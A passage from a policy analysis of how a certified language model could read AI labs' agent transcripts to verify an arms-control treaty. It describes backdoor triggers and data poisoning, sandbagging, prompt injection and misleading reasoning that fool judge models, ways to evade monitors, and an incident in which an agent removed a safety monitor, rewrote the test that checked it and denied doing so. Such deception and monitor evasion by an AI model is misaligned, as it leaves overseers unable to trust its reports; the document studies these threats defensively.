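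However, a host can privately practice evading a public model on its own copy, as Shumailov and colleagues warned. The model's maker also answers to some government, and even an honest maker may have trained on tampered text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents could install a simple trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than a selective lie about one project.

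The parties could instead train a model together. This would follow MacArthur and colleagues' rule for warhead equipment, that neither side may put in a "black box" the other doesn't fully understand. Both sides would see the code and the data, and could train the model to apply the treaty's rubric. But training a capable model from scratch is expensive, nobody can read all of its training text, and each side would have to reveal training methods that it may regard as secrets. A cheaper version would start from a public model and train it further on perhaps 20,000 example transcripts, few enough for people on both sides to read. That would prevent new tampering but would not remove a trigger already in the public model.

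The advantage of a model from a third state or an international body is that neither party made it. However, few states can train a strong model, and those that can have allies and interests of their own. An international body would probably have to start from somebody else's model, so the parties would still have to consider who made it. It would also have trouble hiring. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

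The remaining option is for each party to bring its own model and compare the answers. Each then has at least one reader it trusts, and the verifier could keep its model's weights from the host to make private rehearsal harder. The rule for combining the answers matters a great deal. Suppose each model misses 5% of prohibited transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones, and their errors are unrelated. Applied to the million transcripts in the running example, of which 1,000 are prohibited, the two possible rules give these results:

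| Rule | Prohibited transcripts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | about 3 | about 19,900 |
| Both models must flag | about 98 | about 100 |

Developers train real models on much of the same text, so the models' errors are likely to overlap and the first rule would miss more than three. The larger problem is that either side could rig its model. If both models must flag a transcript, a host can rig its own to flag nothing, which gives it a veto. If one flag is enough, a verifier can rig its model to flag whichever files the verifier most wants to inspect. The working draft proposes adding a computer trusted by a third party and releasing nothing until all the machines agree. That suits hardware running the same calculation, but different language models will often give different answers on borderline cases even when nobody has rigged them, and a deliberate disagreement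 can leak one bit of information.

An older public model seems the best choice for a first agreement, mainly because both sides can examine it fully before committing. A rigged model also poses unequal risks to the two sides. Reporting only quarterly totals limits what a verifier could steal through a rigged model to about 127 bits, but no similar limit applies to what a host could hide with a model rigged to misreport in its favour. The verifier should therefore have more say over the model, and the host more say over the filter on its output. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* applies a similar division of labour to warhead equipment.

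### Who should do the certifying

Past treaties offer some guidance on whether the parties should examine the model themselves or leave the work to an institution. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database from Uppsala University. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%) and in 53% of those in multilateral agreements. A treaty body or an existing outside organisation carried out inspections in the other multilateral mechanisms.

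The figures are indirect evidence, since inspecting a site differs from approving a device, and a count of mechanisms doesn't show how well they worked. They suggest that in an agreement between the US and China, each side would insist on running its own tests of the model. An agreement among many states would more likely leave testing to a common body, because separate tests by every pair of members would be unmanageable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

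Institutions also took a larger role when one party suspected another. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out 9 of 13 challenge verifications but accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms. Even a bilateral agreement might therefore name an outside panel to rule on disputed test results.

MacArthur and colleagues expected reciprocity to restrain both sides, since the host at one visit would be the inspector at the next. That would apply to two states that both run AI laboratories, but not to a regulator checking a company, because the company never inspects the regulator. The company would need another safeguard, such as a right to reject a model that fails the company's leak tests.

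### An acceptance procedure

Warhead practice suggests how the parties might approve a model. The following procedure adapts it, and the quantities are only examples:

1. The parties freeze the weights, the prompt containing the rubric, the settings and all the surrounding software, and compute a hash of the whole package. Any change, even to one word of the prompt, ends the approval.
2. Each side takes an identical copy home and examines it for three months.
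3. Each side writes test cases with correct answers and hands over hashes of both before the test. The verifier concentrates on prohibited work disguised as something else. The host concentrates on lawful work that looks suspicious, and includes invented secrets to see whether any escape.
4. The parties run all the cases on jointly guarded computers, open the answers and count the errors. A panel decides any case whose correct label they dispute.
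5. Specialists from both sides red-team the package, which means that they attack it deliberately. They may write any transcript they like to make the model mislabel work or leak a secret.
6. Both sides sign a certificate with an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and a list of events that would end it sooner.

The hash shows only that nobody has changed the package since the tests. If poor tests let a poor model through, a matching hash confirms that the parties are still using that model, and the information barrier can become security theater.

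Suppose the model catches all 300 planted prohibited cases. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A model with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most 4.9% of the time, so the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, or about 10 of the 1,000 prohibited transcripts. A common shortcut for estimating this bound when a test has no misses is to divide three by the number of cases. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no misses.

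Testing for false alarms takes far more cases, because nearly all transcripts are lawful. If the model wrongly flags none of 300 lawful cases, its false-alarm rate could still be close to 1%, which is far too high for a million transcripts. To show with the same confidence that it would raise no more than 100 false alarms a quarter, testers would need about 30,000 lawful cases, with none wrongly flagged.

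These bounds hold only for cases like those in the test. If the 300 prohibited cases cover ten kinds of violation, with 30 of each, a perfect score limits the miss rate for any one kind only to about 9.5%. It provides no bound for kinds that the test left out. The verifier has to invent its prohibited cases or produce them by running agents on sham projects. The host knows how its teams write and can choose a style that the test didn't cover. The verifier could ask for anonymised samples of the host's ordinary work to base its test cases on, though the host may see that as another leak.

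Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing, but if the parties try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The parties should record every attempt and use fresh cases each time, because a model adjusted until it passes the old cases may have learned only those cases.

Test cases are at least easier to hide than plutonium samples because they are ordinary files. A verifier can mix them with other files without the host knowing which are tests, and can keep doing so after the model is approved.

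### Hidden triggers

Ordinary test cases, however many, cannot rule out a trigger that none of them contains. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this. Its first method adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives whatever answer the attacker wants when an input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with realistic computing power who can only feed in inputs and read the answers cannot find a case where the two models differ.

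In the treaty setting, a host that had tampered with the model could hide a signature in its 1,000 prohibited transcripts, for instance in random-looking file names, and the model would label them all "permitted". The model would still score perfectly on the verifier's 300 cases, and expanding the test to 300,000 cases would not reveal the tampering.

A tester who can examine the weights might notice the mechanism that checks the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a second method, for certain simple networks with randomly chosen features, whose backdoor nobody can detect efficiently even with the weights and the training data. It tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and its proof also rests on cryptographic assumptions. They did not prove the same for large language models, but parties training a model together should still generate the random numbers jointly.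 TRIS similarly combined random seeds from the host and the inspector so that neither could work out the device's secret key alone.

Researchers have since had some success in finding planted behaviour in real language models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is a strong argument against choosing any model whose owner only lets the verifier query it.

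In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. Models with triggers tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. The scanner extracts fragments of those examples, feeds them back into the model and looks for unusual internal patterns. It needs access to the model's weights, and it suits triggers that produce a fixed response. "Permitted" is a fixed response, but it is also the normal answer to almost every transcript, so a trigger that produces it could be harder to notice than one that produces something odd.

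A model that deliberately performs badly seems harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to hide some of their abilities and another team try to identify those models. The second team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Brief further training on correct examples restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so treating improvement as proof of sandbagging would lead to false accusations.

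These methods make tampering riskier, because a party that plants a trigger can't be sure that later scanners won't find it. But they have been tested mostly on triggers that researchers planted themselves, and a state's specialists could train a model to defeat every published scanner. Choosing a model that the host had no chance to influence is better protection, because the host can use a trigger only if it knows what the trigger is.

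### When the host's agents outgrow the model

A certified model stays frozen while the host's agents improve. Andersson Sundén and colleagues noted that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If the parties choose a model that is already six months old, spend six months approving it and use it for a year, it will be two years old by the end, or one to four cycles behind.

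An older model can probably still understand much of what newer agents do, since recognising an experiment takes less skill than inventing one. If the transcript shows that an agent changed a training procedure and ran 12 tests on it, the model can recognise the experiment without understanding why the change worked. The difference in ability becomes dangerous when the commands no longer make the purpose of the work clear. Stronger agents might split a project into pieces that each look routine, or use mathematics that the older model can't follow. A host could also set its newest agents to search for wording that fools the older model.

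The working draft lists as an open question whether AI progress will strengthen the classifiers as much as the systems they monitor. The parties could at least measure the gap. Each time the host starts using a stronger agent, they could have it produce new test cases and check how many the certified model still labels correctly. If the score fell below an agreed level, the certificate would end early. A rising share of "unsure" labels would be another warning, though an overconfident model might not use that label.

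Using the host's newest model as the reader would close the gap in ability, and the outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026 relied on the host's own model. But a treaty verifier who did this would be trusting a model that the suspected party had trained, possibly with a trigger in it.

If the total for prohibited work rises from 0 to 400 after the parties replace the certified model, the host may have started a project, or the new model may be recognising one that the old model missed. The parties should run both models on the same quarter's transcripts before retiring the old one. They would also need to start approving each replacement well before the current certificate expires, or they would have to choose between using an outdated model and having none.

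The commitments also make it possible to recheck transcripts years later. The working draft points out that a verifier can go back to old records with newer software, so a cheat has to fool future readers as well as the present one. If a host must keep its transcripts for five years, a model approved in the fourth year could reread those from the first. The host would have to accept that its old secrets may be examined by a model that doesn't exist when it signs the agreement, and it would want the right to certify that model too.

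## Running the model on the true record

Suppose the parties have certified a model, and at the end of the quarter the verifier receives a signed report of 0 prohibited transcripts and 1,000,000 permitted ones. In the running example the true number of prohibited transcripts is 1,000, and a good model would have caught nearly all of them. A host that wants a clean report therefore has to cheat somewhere between the agents' work and the signature. Each step in between needs its own evidence:

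| What the verifier needs to know | Evidence | Fraud it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The files are the ones the host committed to | The reading computer hashes each file and compares the result with the commitment | Rewriting awkward transcripts once an inspection is coming |
| Every committed file went in | The computer checks the files off against the full list of commitments | Leaving out the 1,000 |
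| The certified model read them | An attestation, an exact repeat of the run, or a cryptographic proof | Using another model, or adding a line to the prompt |
| The output came from this reading | One signature or proof covering the files, the model and the output | Editing the totals, or attaching the report from a different run |

A single signature has to cover the files, the model and the totals. If each had its own signature, the host could produce a false report by combining the signatures for the right files and model with signed totals from a run on different files. The signature should also cover a random number that the verifier supplies for each inspection, or the host could send last quarter's report again.

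### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment fixes a record only once the host has handed the commitment over. Before computing the hash, the host could have its logging software replace "new training method" with "maintenance script", and the altered file would match its hash. It could commit to 999,000 transcripts and delete the other 1,000, since the verifier doesn't know how many runs there were. It could also run the prohibited project in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Altered records are a practical worry, since outside investigators at OpenAI found some in 2026.

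Early commitments help a little, because a host that must send a hash within a minute of each step an agent takes has to falsify the record while the agents work, before it knows how the project will turn out or what inspectors will ask. A host that sends its hashes at the end of the quarter has three months to edit. But a program can rename things in milliseconds, so early hashes won't stop a host that planned the deception. To stop such a host, the verifier needs its own device to record what the agents' computers send and receive, or a way to test whether the agents could have produced the text on file.

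### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives a detailed protocol for everything after the commitment. It is a general design for questioning a private collection of files, and Rowstron, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested it on software. A language model called the auditor runs in a TEE and answers the verifier's questions about files that stay with the host. A session goes as follows:

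1. The host signs a ticket containing a one-time number, the date, the most questions the verifier may ask (for example 40) and the most file requests the auditor may make per question (for example 50).
2. The host starts the auditor, which creates a fresh pair of signing keys. The TEE's hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the auditor's program to those keys and to the ticket. The program's code is public, so the host and the verifier can both check that the right one is running.
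3. The host hashes every file and sends the auditor a signed list of the hashes.
4. The verifier asks a question. To answer it, the auditor can list files, search them and read them. It hashes each file it receives and stops the session if the result differs from the list.
5. The host and the auditor each add every request and reply to a hash chain. The starting value H₀ is a hash of the file list and the ticket, and each later value Hᵢ is a hash of Hᵢ₋₁, the new request and the new reply. Changing one exchange would change every later value, so neither side can alter the history unnoticed.
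6. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error, and a simple filter blocks anything else. The host countersigns the answer together with the latest value in the chain, and the auditor then signs a certificate for the verifier.
7. At the end, the auditor encrypts a full log of its reasoning so that only the host can open it. The host can produce the log later in a dispute.

Each question has four possible answers, so it reveals at most 2 bits, and 40 questions reveal at most 80. Without a limit on questions, a verifier could extract a secret one bit at a time by asking whether the first bit of a key is 1, then the second, and so on. A common encryption key has 256 bits, so revealing all of it would take at least four sessions. A treaty would need a limit that covers all sessions together.

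Parts of the protocol would have to change for a treaty. The host makes the list of hashes when the session starts, so the list prevents the host from changing files during the audit but not beforehand. The auditor would therefore have to compare the files with commitments the verifier already holds. The host also sees each answer before countersigning it and could refuse to sign an unwelcome one, so the parties would have to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

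Forty questions are also far too few to cover a million transcripts one by one. The verifier would have to ask whether any transcript shows prohibited work, and the auditor would have to find it with a search tool that the host operates. Rowstron points out that the auditor can catch the host hiding a file from a search if the auditor later opens that file, but it may never do so. It would be safer, though slower, to have the model read every file on the list and report only totals. This is still practical. Simple questions in Rowstron's test took between 16 and 126 seconds. At 45 seconds per transcript, 100 copies of the model could read a million transcripts in about five days.

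### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron took the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treated it as private, and had the system answer five questions about each codebase. Two were whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. The other three were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 questions in total.

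As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase. The system correctly answered no to both paper questions in all 21 cases. With the right papers, 37 of its 42 answers were as expected, and Rowstron judged the other five correct after inspecting them. In an audit of Rowstron's own unfinished code, the system also detected that the draft paper described a limit on questions that the code did not yet have.

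The other three questions did not depend on the paper, so swapping it should not have changed their answers. Yet 18 of those 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron describes them as borderline cases. Asking whether an agent was maintaining a program or inventing a new method is more like these questions than like asking whether some code matches a paper, so a treaty model might also label the same transcript differently on different days. An inspector who repeats a run and gets a different label can't tell whether the host cheated.

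Rowstron also checked the answers with a coding tool that had full access to the files. The tool disagreed with 11 answers. In one case, the system had called a codebase complete, but the tool found no working logic in the source files. The tool and the system both used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so this check would not have caught errors they shared.

The experiment tested the model's reading of the files much more than the security. The test computer's processor had no suitable TEE, so Rowstron emulated both the TEE and the attestation. The auditor also sent the files it read to Google, which ran the model. No host would send military transcripts to an outside company. Real attestation would also have covered only the auditor's program, not the model on Google's computers. The design includes a private mode that runs a smaller open model inside the TEE, but Rowstron did not evaluate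 it.

### Weak points of trusted execution environments

Even a real trusted execution environment (TEE) would be an awkward fit here. Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the machine's owner. Under the treaty, the host owns both the machine and the data, so the verifier depends on the TEE mainly for its signature. A host that extracted the signing key could attest to a run that never happened.

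The host could also work on the machine in private for as long as it liked. Someone with physical access can open the case, probe the connections between processor and memory, or disturb the power supply at a chosen moment to cause a useful error. Software attacks are also possible. Rowstron lists some that infer secrets from a processor's timing, its power use, or the instructions it runs early because it predicts they will be needed, and warns that the time a language model takes on each word can reveal the text it is processing.

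An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip and its keys. China would have little reason to accept an American processor's signature as evidence about an American laboratory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist a foreign government, let alone the vendors' own. Guards and cameras from both sides could make physical attacks harder, but they would not protect against a flaw built into the chip. TEEs therefore seem better suited to a regulator checking a domestic company, where both sides may accept the same manufacturer.

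### A design without a shared chip

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that working draft for states that have no chip they all trust. The design's two main parts are a recorder on the network cables and a guarded room for examining the recordings.

The recorder is a network tap. A passive splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the light in the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. A simple device with no software hashes the copied traffic and sends out only the hashes. The host has to keep its own copy of the traffic. It receives the same hashes and recomputes them from that copy to make sure the device sends nothing else. The tap doesn't send the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message.

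With the tap, the host no longer decides what goes into the commitments for agent transcripts. The tap can record an agent's instructions, replies and tool results because these normally pass in and out of the servers that run the model. If the host deletes 1,000 transcripts, their hashes remain and the host can't produce the matching data. The host could still lie to its own agents, because the tap records that an agent received a test result but not whether anyone ran the test. The tap also records nothing at data centres outside the agreement, and Cankaya leaves finding those to other methods.

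The guarded room is on the host's site and is air-gapped, meaning that it has no outside connections except the few that both sides control. It contains at least three computers, one each for the host, the verifier and a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. An examination works like this:

1. The verifier sends a list of hashes into the room over a link that carries data in one direction only.
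2. The host supplies the matching data. If any is missing, or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the check.
3. Each computer reassembles the files, repeats the host's AI computation to confirm that it gives the recorded output, and runs the agreed screening program.
4. The computers compare results. If they differ, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.
5. The host's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. It can also delay messages at random to hide their timing. The verifier's computer gets a copy of what went out, to check that the host changed nothing.

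To release a false result, a cheat would have to make all three computers give the same wrong answer. The verifier's computer can't leak much, because its output is released only if the other two computers produce the same one. Both protections depend on the computers not sharing a weakness. If all three run the same model, a trigger in that model could affect them all.

No side makes every kind of fast AI chip itself, so each party may have to run the heavy calculation on processors it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes pairing these processors with a small, simple computer that the party does trust. The trusted computer gives the fast processor the input but withholds the output the host claimed, so that a rigged processor can't simply copy it. The trusted computer then compares the processor's output with the claimed one.

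The design has not yet been built. The draft leaves open how to power the machines safely, how to install them without tampering and how to raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress. It aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Leaks would be most dangerous in the guarded room, since the verifier's machines there handle raw secrets, but the room may need only about three racks of equipment, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

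### Repeating the computation exactly

Comparing outputs works only if computers that run the model without tampering all produce the same output, and this is hard to ensure with language models. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, split each sum into parts, and different chips and programs split it differently. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and then everything it writes afterwards, including the label.

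Many engineers treat these differences as random noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on widely used software with no special settings. Repeated runs matched in every bit as long as the type of chip, the software and the division of work stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models with compressed integer weights, whose software let parallel additions finish in whatever order they happened to. To repeat a run, an inspector needs to know:

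- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the host divided the model among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the model picks its words partly at random, the inspector also needs the random numbers it used.

The inspector doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In a test on one of the main building blocks of the small model Qwen3-4B, using a text of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the real chip. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor with no loss of precision.

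Measurements in *Signed but Steerable* (2026) suggest that recording the batch size is not always enough to reproduce a result. The paper tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs were identical there too, and results shifted slightly with batch size and hardware. But with one kind of 8-bit arithmetic, a result changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch. Cankaya saw no such effect in his tests, but he suggests recording whole batches as an alternative, which a host using this arithmetic would need to do.

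With replay, the treaty arrangement could need much less computing in the guarded room, because the host could run the agreed model on all 1,000,000 transcripts using its own computers and hand over a commitment to each label. Each commitment would need to include a random string, because otherwise anyone could hash all eight possible labels and see which one matched. The verifier would then choose some of the transcripts, and the room's computers would rerun the model on them. A host that had changed a label or used a different model would fail the check on any affected transcript the verifier chose.

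Replaying the host's own agents also tests whether a transcript is real. If the host wrote a harmless transcript by hand, its agent would be very unlikely to produce the same words from the same inputs. To pass the check with a fake transcript, the host would have to run the agent on a made-up task with made-up tool results, which is more work than editing a file but still possible. Replaying the agents would also require the host to bring their weights into the room, and those may be the most valuable secret it has.

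Ordinary processors could handle a modest sample. Cankaya estimated that replaying 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a large model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone. Including the extra computation needed to imitate a GPU, it would take at least ten times as many. The imitation has not yet run a model of that size, and it covers only NVIDIA chips and not training.

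### The cost of determinism

A reader of the working draft objected that exact replay is much harder for a host than the draft suggests. All the software has to behave identically every time, including outside companies' code that the host can't change, and any update could break exact replay. The host would have to freeze its software or keep retesting it indefinitely. That would slow both lawful and prohibited work, and give everyone a reason to move serious work to computers outside the agreement.

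Cankaya replied that inference is already normally repeatable. Standard software gives identical results under fixed conditions, which anyone can confirm by running the same request repeatedly. Replay still works if an update changes the results, as long as the inspector knows which version ran. He added that developers want repeatable results for their own reasons, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models give the same output whatever the batch size. Earlier software that achieved this processed about 20% less text per second, but DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown.

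The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so an inspector would need a lot of computation to repeat one step from the middle. Training software also uses more of the additions that finish in an unpredictable order. Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem and suggests starting with inference.

Most of the objection does not apply to checking transcripts. Language models write transcripts by inference, and the agreed model reads them the same way. The parties choose the agreed model's software and freeze it at certification, so making its runs repeatable does not hinder the host's research. Replaying the host's agents would burden the host more, because it would have to keep every old version of its software and weights for as long as inspectors could ask for them.

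### Zero-knowledge proofs of the reading

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim about an exact computation. "The certified model, given this prompt and the file with this hash, outputs *permitted*" is such a claim, so in principle the host could prove it without showing anyone the file. The verifier would then need no computer on the host's site, so the host would not have to worry about what one might leak. The working draft treats this as its fallback if the proofs come to require little enough computation.

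Until recently, cryptographic proofs that a model had processed a given input took a great deal of computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the model, using integer arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly.

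Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with partners at two universities and a company. It handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds.

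| System | Model size | Text per proof | GPU time per proof | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | The weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds | The weights |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Nothing guaranteed |

The developers measured these times themselves, on different GPUs. FlashProve's main test proved only one word of output per request, though that could be enough for a label. Proving is still far slower than running the model. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation by proving only a sample of a model's layers, but it reports just one run on its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

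At these speeds, cost alone no longer rules out proofs. Sable took 398 seconds for a text of 16,384 tokens. A million transcripts of that length would take 1,000 GPUs about four and a half days and cost roughly $275,000 at the rental price Solberg used. Many agent transcripts are longer, and the cost rises faster than the length. But the verifier could ask for proofs of only a sample. Proving that the text matches its hash should add very little, since Solberg also built a proof for a common hash function that takes about three millionths of a second per 64-byte block.

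The main obstacle is that these systems are designed to hide the model's weights rather than its input. They are meant for a customer who knows the question and the answer and wants to check which model replied. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve's checker needs the question, the reply and a fingerprint of the weights. In a treaty, the weights can be public, but the "question" is the transcript the host wants to protect. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and its proofs reveal some information about the computation. The underlying mathematics can hide inputs too, but somebody would have to build and test a system that does so for long transcripts.

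Both new systems also produce proofs for an integer version of the model, which behaves a little differently from the usual one. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. These differences would make it hard to prove anything about transcripts that the host's agents have already written with ordinary arithmetic. They matter much less for the agreed model, because the parties could test and certify the integer version from the start.

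Until a suitable prover exists, rival states would probably have to rely on the guarded room and exact replay, which need engineering and a lot of guarding but no new cryptography. Proofs could later replace the room for the reading, but states would still need the taps, because a proof about a falsified transcript is just as valid as a proof about a true one.

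## How a host could mislead the model through its inputs

Even when the certified model reads the true record, the host has shaped that record. The host writes its agents' instructions, names the projects and files, divides the work among agents, decides what happens outside any transcript, and controls how many transcripts there are. The host could use each of these to get prohibited work labelled "permitted".

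### Text addressed to the reading model

The most direct way is prompt injection, in which the host places instructions to the model inside the transcript. The model receives the rubric and the transcript as one sequence of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will take instructions only from the rubric and treat the transcript only as evidence. Rowstron considers it infeasible to filter out injected instructions, because the auditor has to read the raw files to judge them.

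The standard defence is to separate data from instructions strictly. The parties fix the rubric at certification, mark the start and end of the transcript with markers that text inside it can't imitate, and train the model to treat everything between them as material to judge. The verifier then can't add a follow-up question without a new approval. A filter that passes only the agreed labels protects the host's secrets but does little for the verifier, because a misled model can still output "permitted", which the filter would let through.

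The newest models resist hidden instructions much better than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each of the 1,000 prohibited transcripts in the running example carried one such attack, then at these rates the attack would work in about 38 transcripts at the lower resistance and about 2 at the higher, too few to hide the project in either case. However, these rates are averages over many attacks, and a host would reuse the one that works best. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test. An older public model, which is otherwise the best choice for a first agreement, would probably do worse.

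Tests of models acting as judges have given worse results. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tried 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, changing only the prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The 2025 study also tested a commercial judging service run by Alibaba. Ordinary attacks failed, but a combined attack raised the service's average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the 2025 study's strongest attacks could get judges to pass 100% of harmful outputs as safe. Most current models are newer than those in the 2025 study, so the exact figures matter less than the prompt's large effect. The parties should attack several wordings of the rubric before they freeze one.

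Among the defences in the 2025 study, an extra model call that only looks for manipulation gave one of the better balances between robustness and usefulness. In the treaty system, this would roughly double the computation needed to read each transcript. It would also raise false alarms, because lawful transcripts are full of instructions. Agents give each other orders, open web pages that contain attacks, and test their own models against prompt injection. A transcript that fails this check should therefore be labelled "unsure" and examined more closely.

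### Misleading names and stated purposes

A host can also describe a prohibited experiment as maintenance in the file names, the assignment and everything else it tells its agents. The transcript then accurately records agents working under a false description. The rubric already requires the model to go by commands and results, but a model may not follow that rule well.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether an agent's written reasoning can mislead a model that judges its work, using 800 recorded runs of agents doing web tasks such as booking and shopping. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged whether each agent had completed its task. Accepting a failed run corresponds to passing a prohibited transcript. Rewrites that changed only the tone typically led judges to accept 5 to 10 percentage points more of the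 failed runs. Rewrites that added false claims of progress caused a larger increase, and two of the nine judges accepted more than half of the failed runs.

Warning the judges not to trust the agents' reasoning helped some of them much more than others. The table shows how much the false claims raised the share of failed runs accepted, in percentage points:

| Judge | Without a warning | With a warning |
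|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

Judges with similar accuracy on the original runs differed widely in how easily the rewrites misled them, so a certification test made up of straightforward transcripts would be a poor measure of this risk. Judges that resisted the rewrites better also often recognised fewer of the real successes, which would mean more false alarms in a treaty system. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

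The defence is to check a job's stated purpose against its code and chip use. For example, a job described as maintenance needs an explanation if it changes a training procedure and then occupies 256 chips for a week. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a Claude-based inspector read measurements such as power, memory use and temperature, and judged whether chips were training a model or running one. Such measurements are too coarse to identify prohibited research on their own, but they can expose a false description. These checks require giving the agreed model the code and usage data as well as the transcripts, so it has more text to read, the host has to commit to more records, and the guarded room holds more secrets.

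An incident at OpenAI shows why the code matters even when nobody plans to deceive an auditor. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that on 6 October 2026, Astra removed a safety monitor from a program while adapting it to match a reference version. It also replaced the test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. It then reported the job as finished without mentioning the change, and denied removing the monitor when the developer asked. Anyone relying on the agent's account would have been misled, but the change was plain in the code.

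### Work that no single transcript shows

Suppose one agent edits the data loader in the Heron example, another runs what its instructions call a reliability test, and a third adds up computing costs. A model that reads each transcript separately could reasonably label all three as maintenance.

The agreed model would have to read related transcripts together, but it is hard to know which ones are related. A million transcripts form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare. Project names are unreliable because the host can choose them to make related work look unrelated. The work itself provides better links, such as two agents editing the same file or one agent using another's output. Fifty linked transcripts of 20,000 tokens each add up to a million tokens, which may be too long to read closely in one pass. The model could first write a short factual record of each transcript and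 then judge the records as a group. The records can stay in the guarded room, but the extra step takes computing time and may omit important details. A host can still break the links by having people carry results from one project to another.

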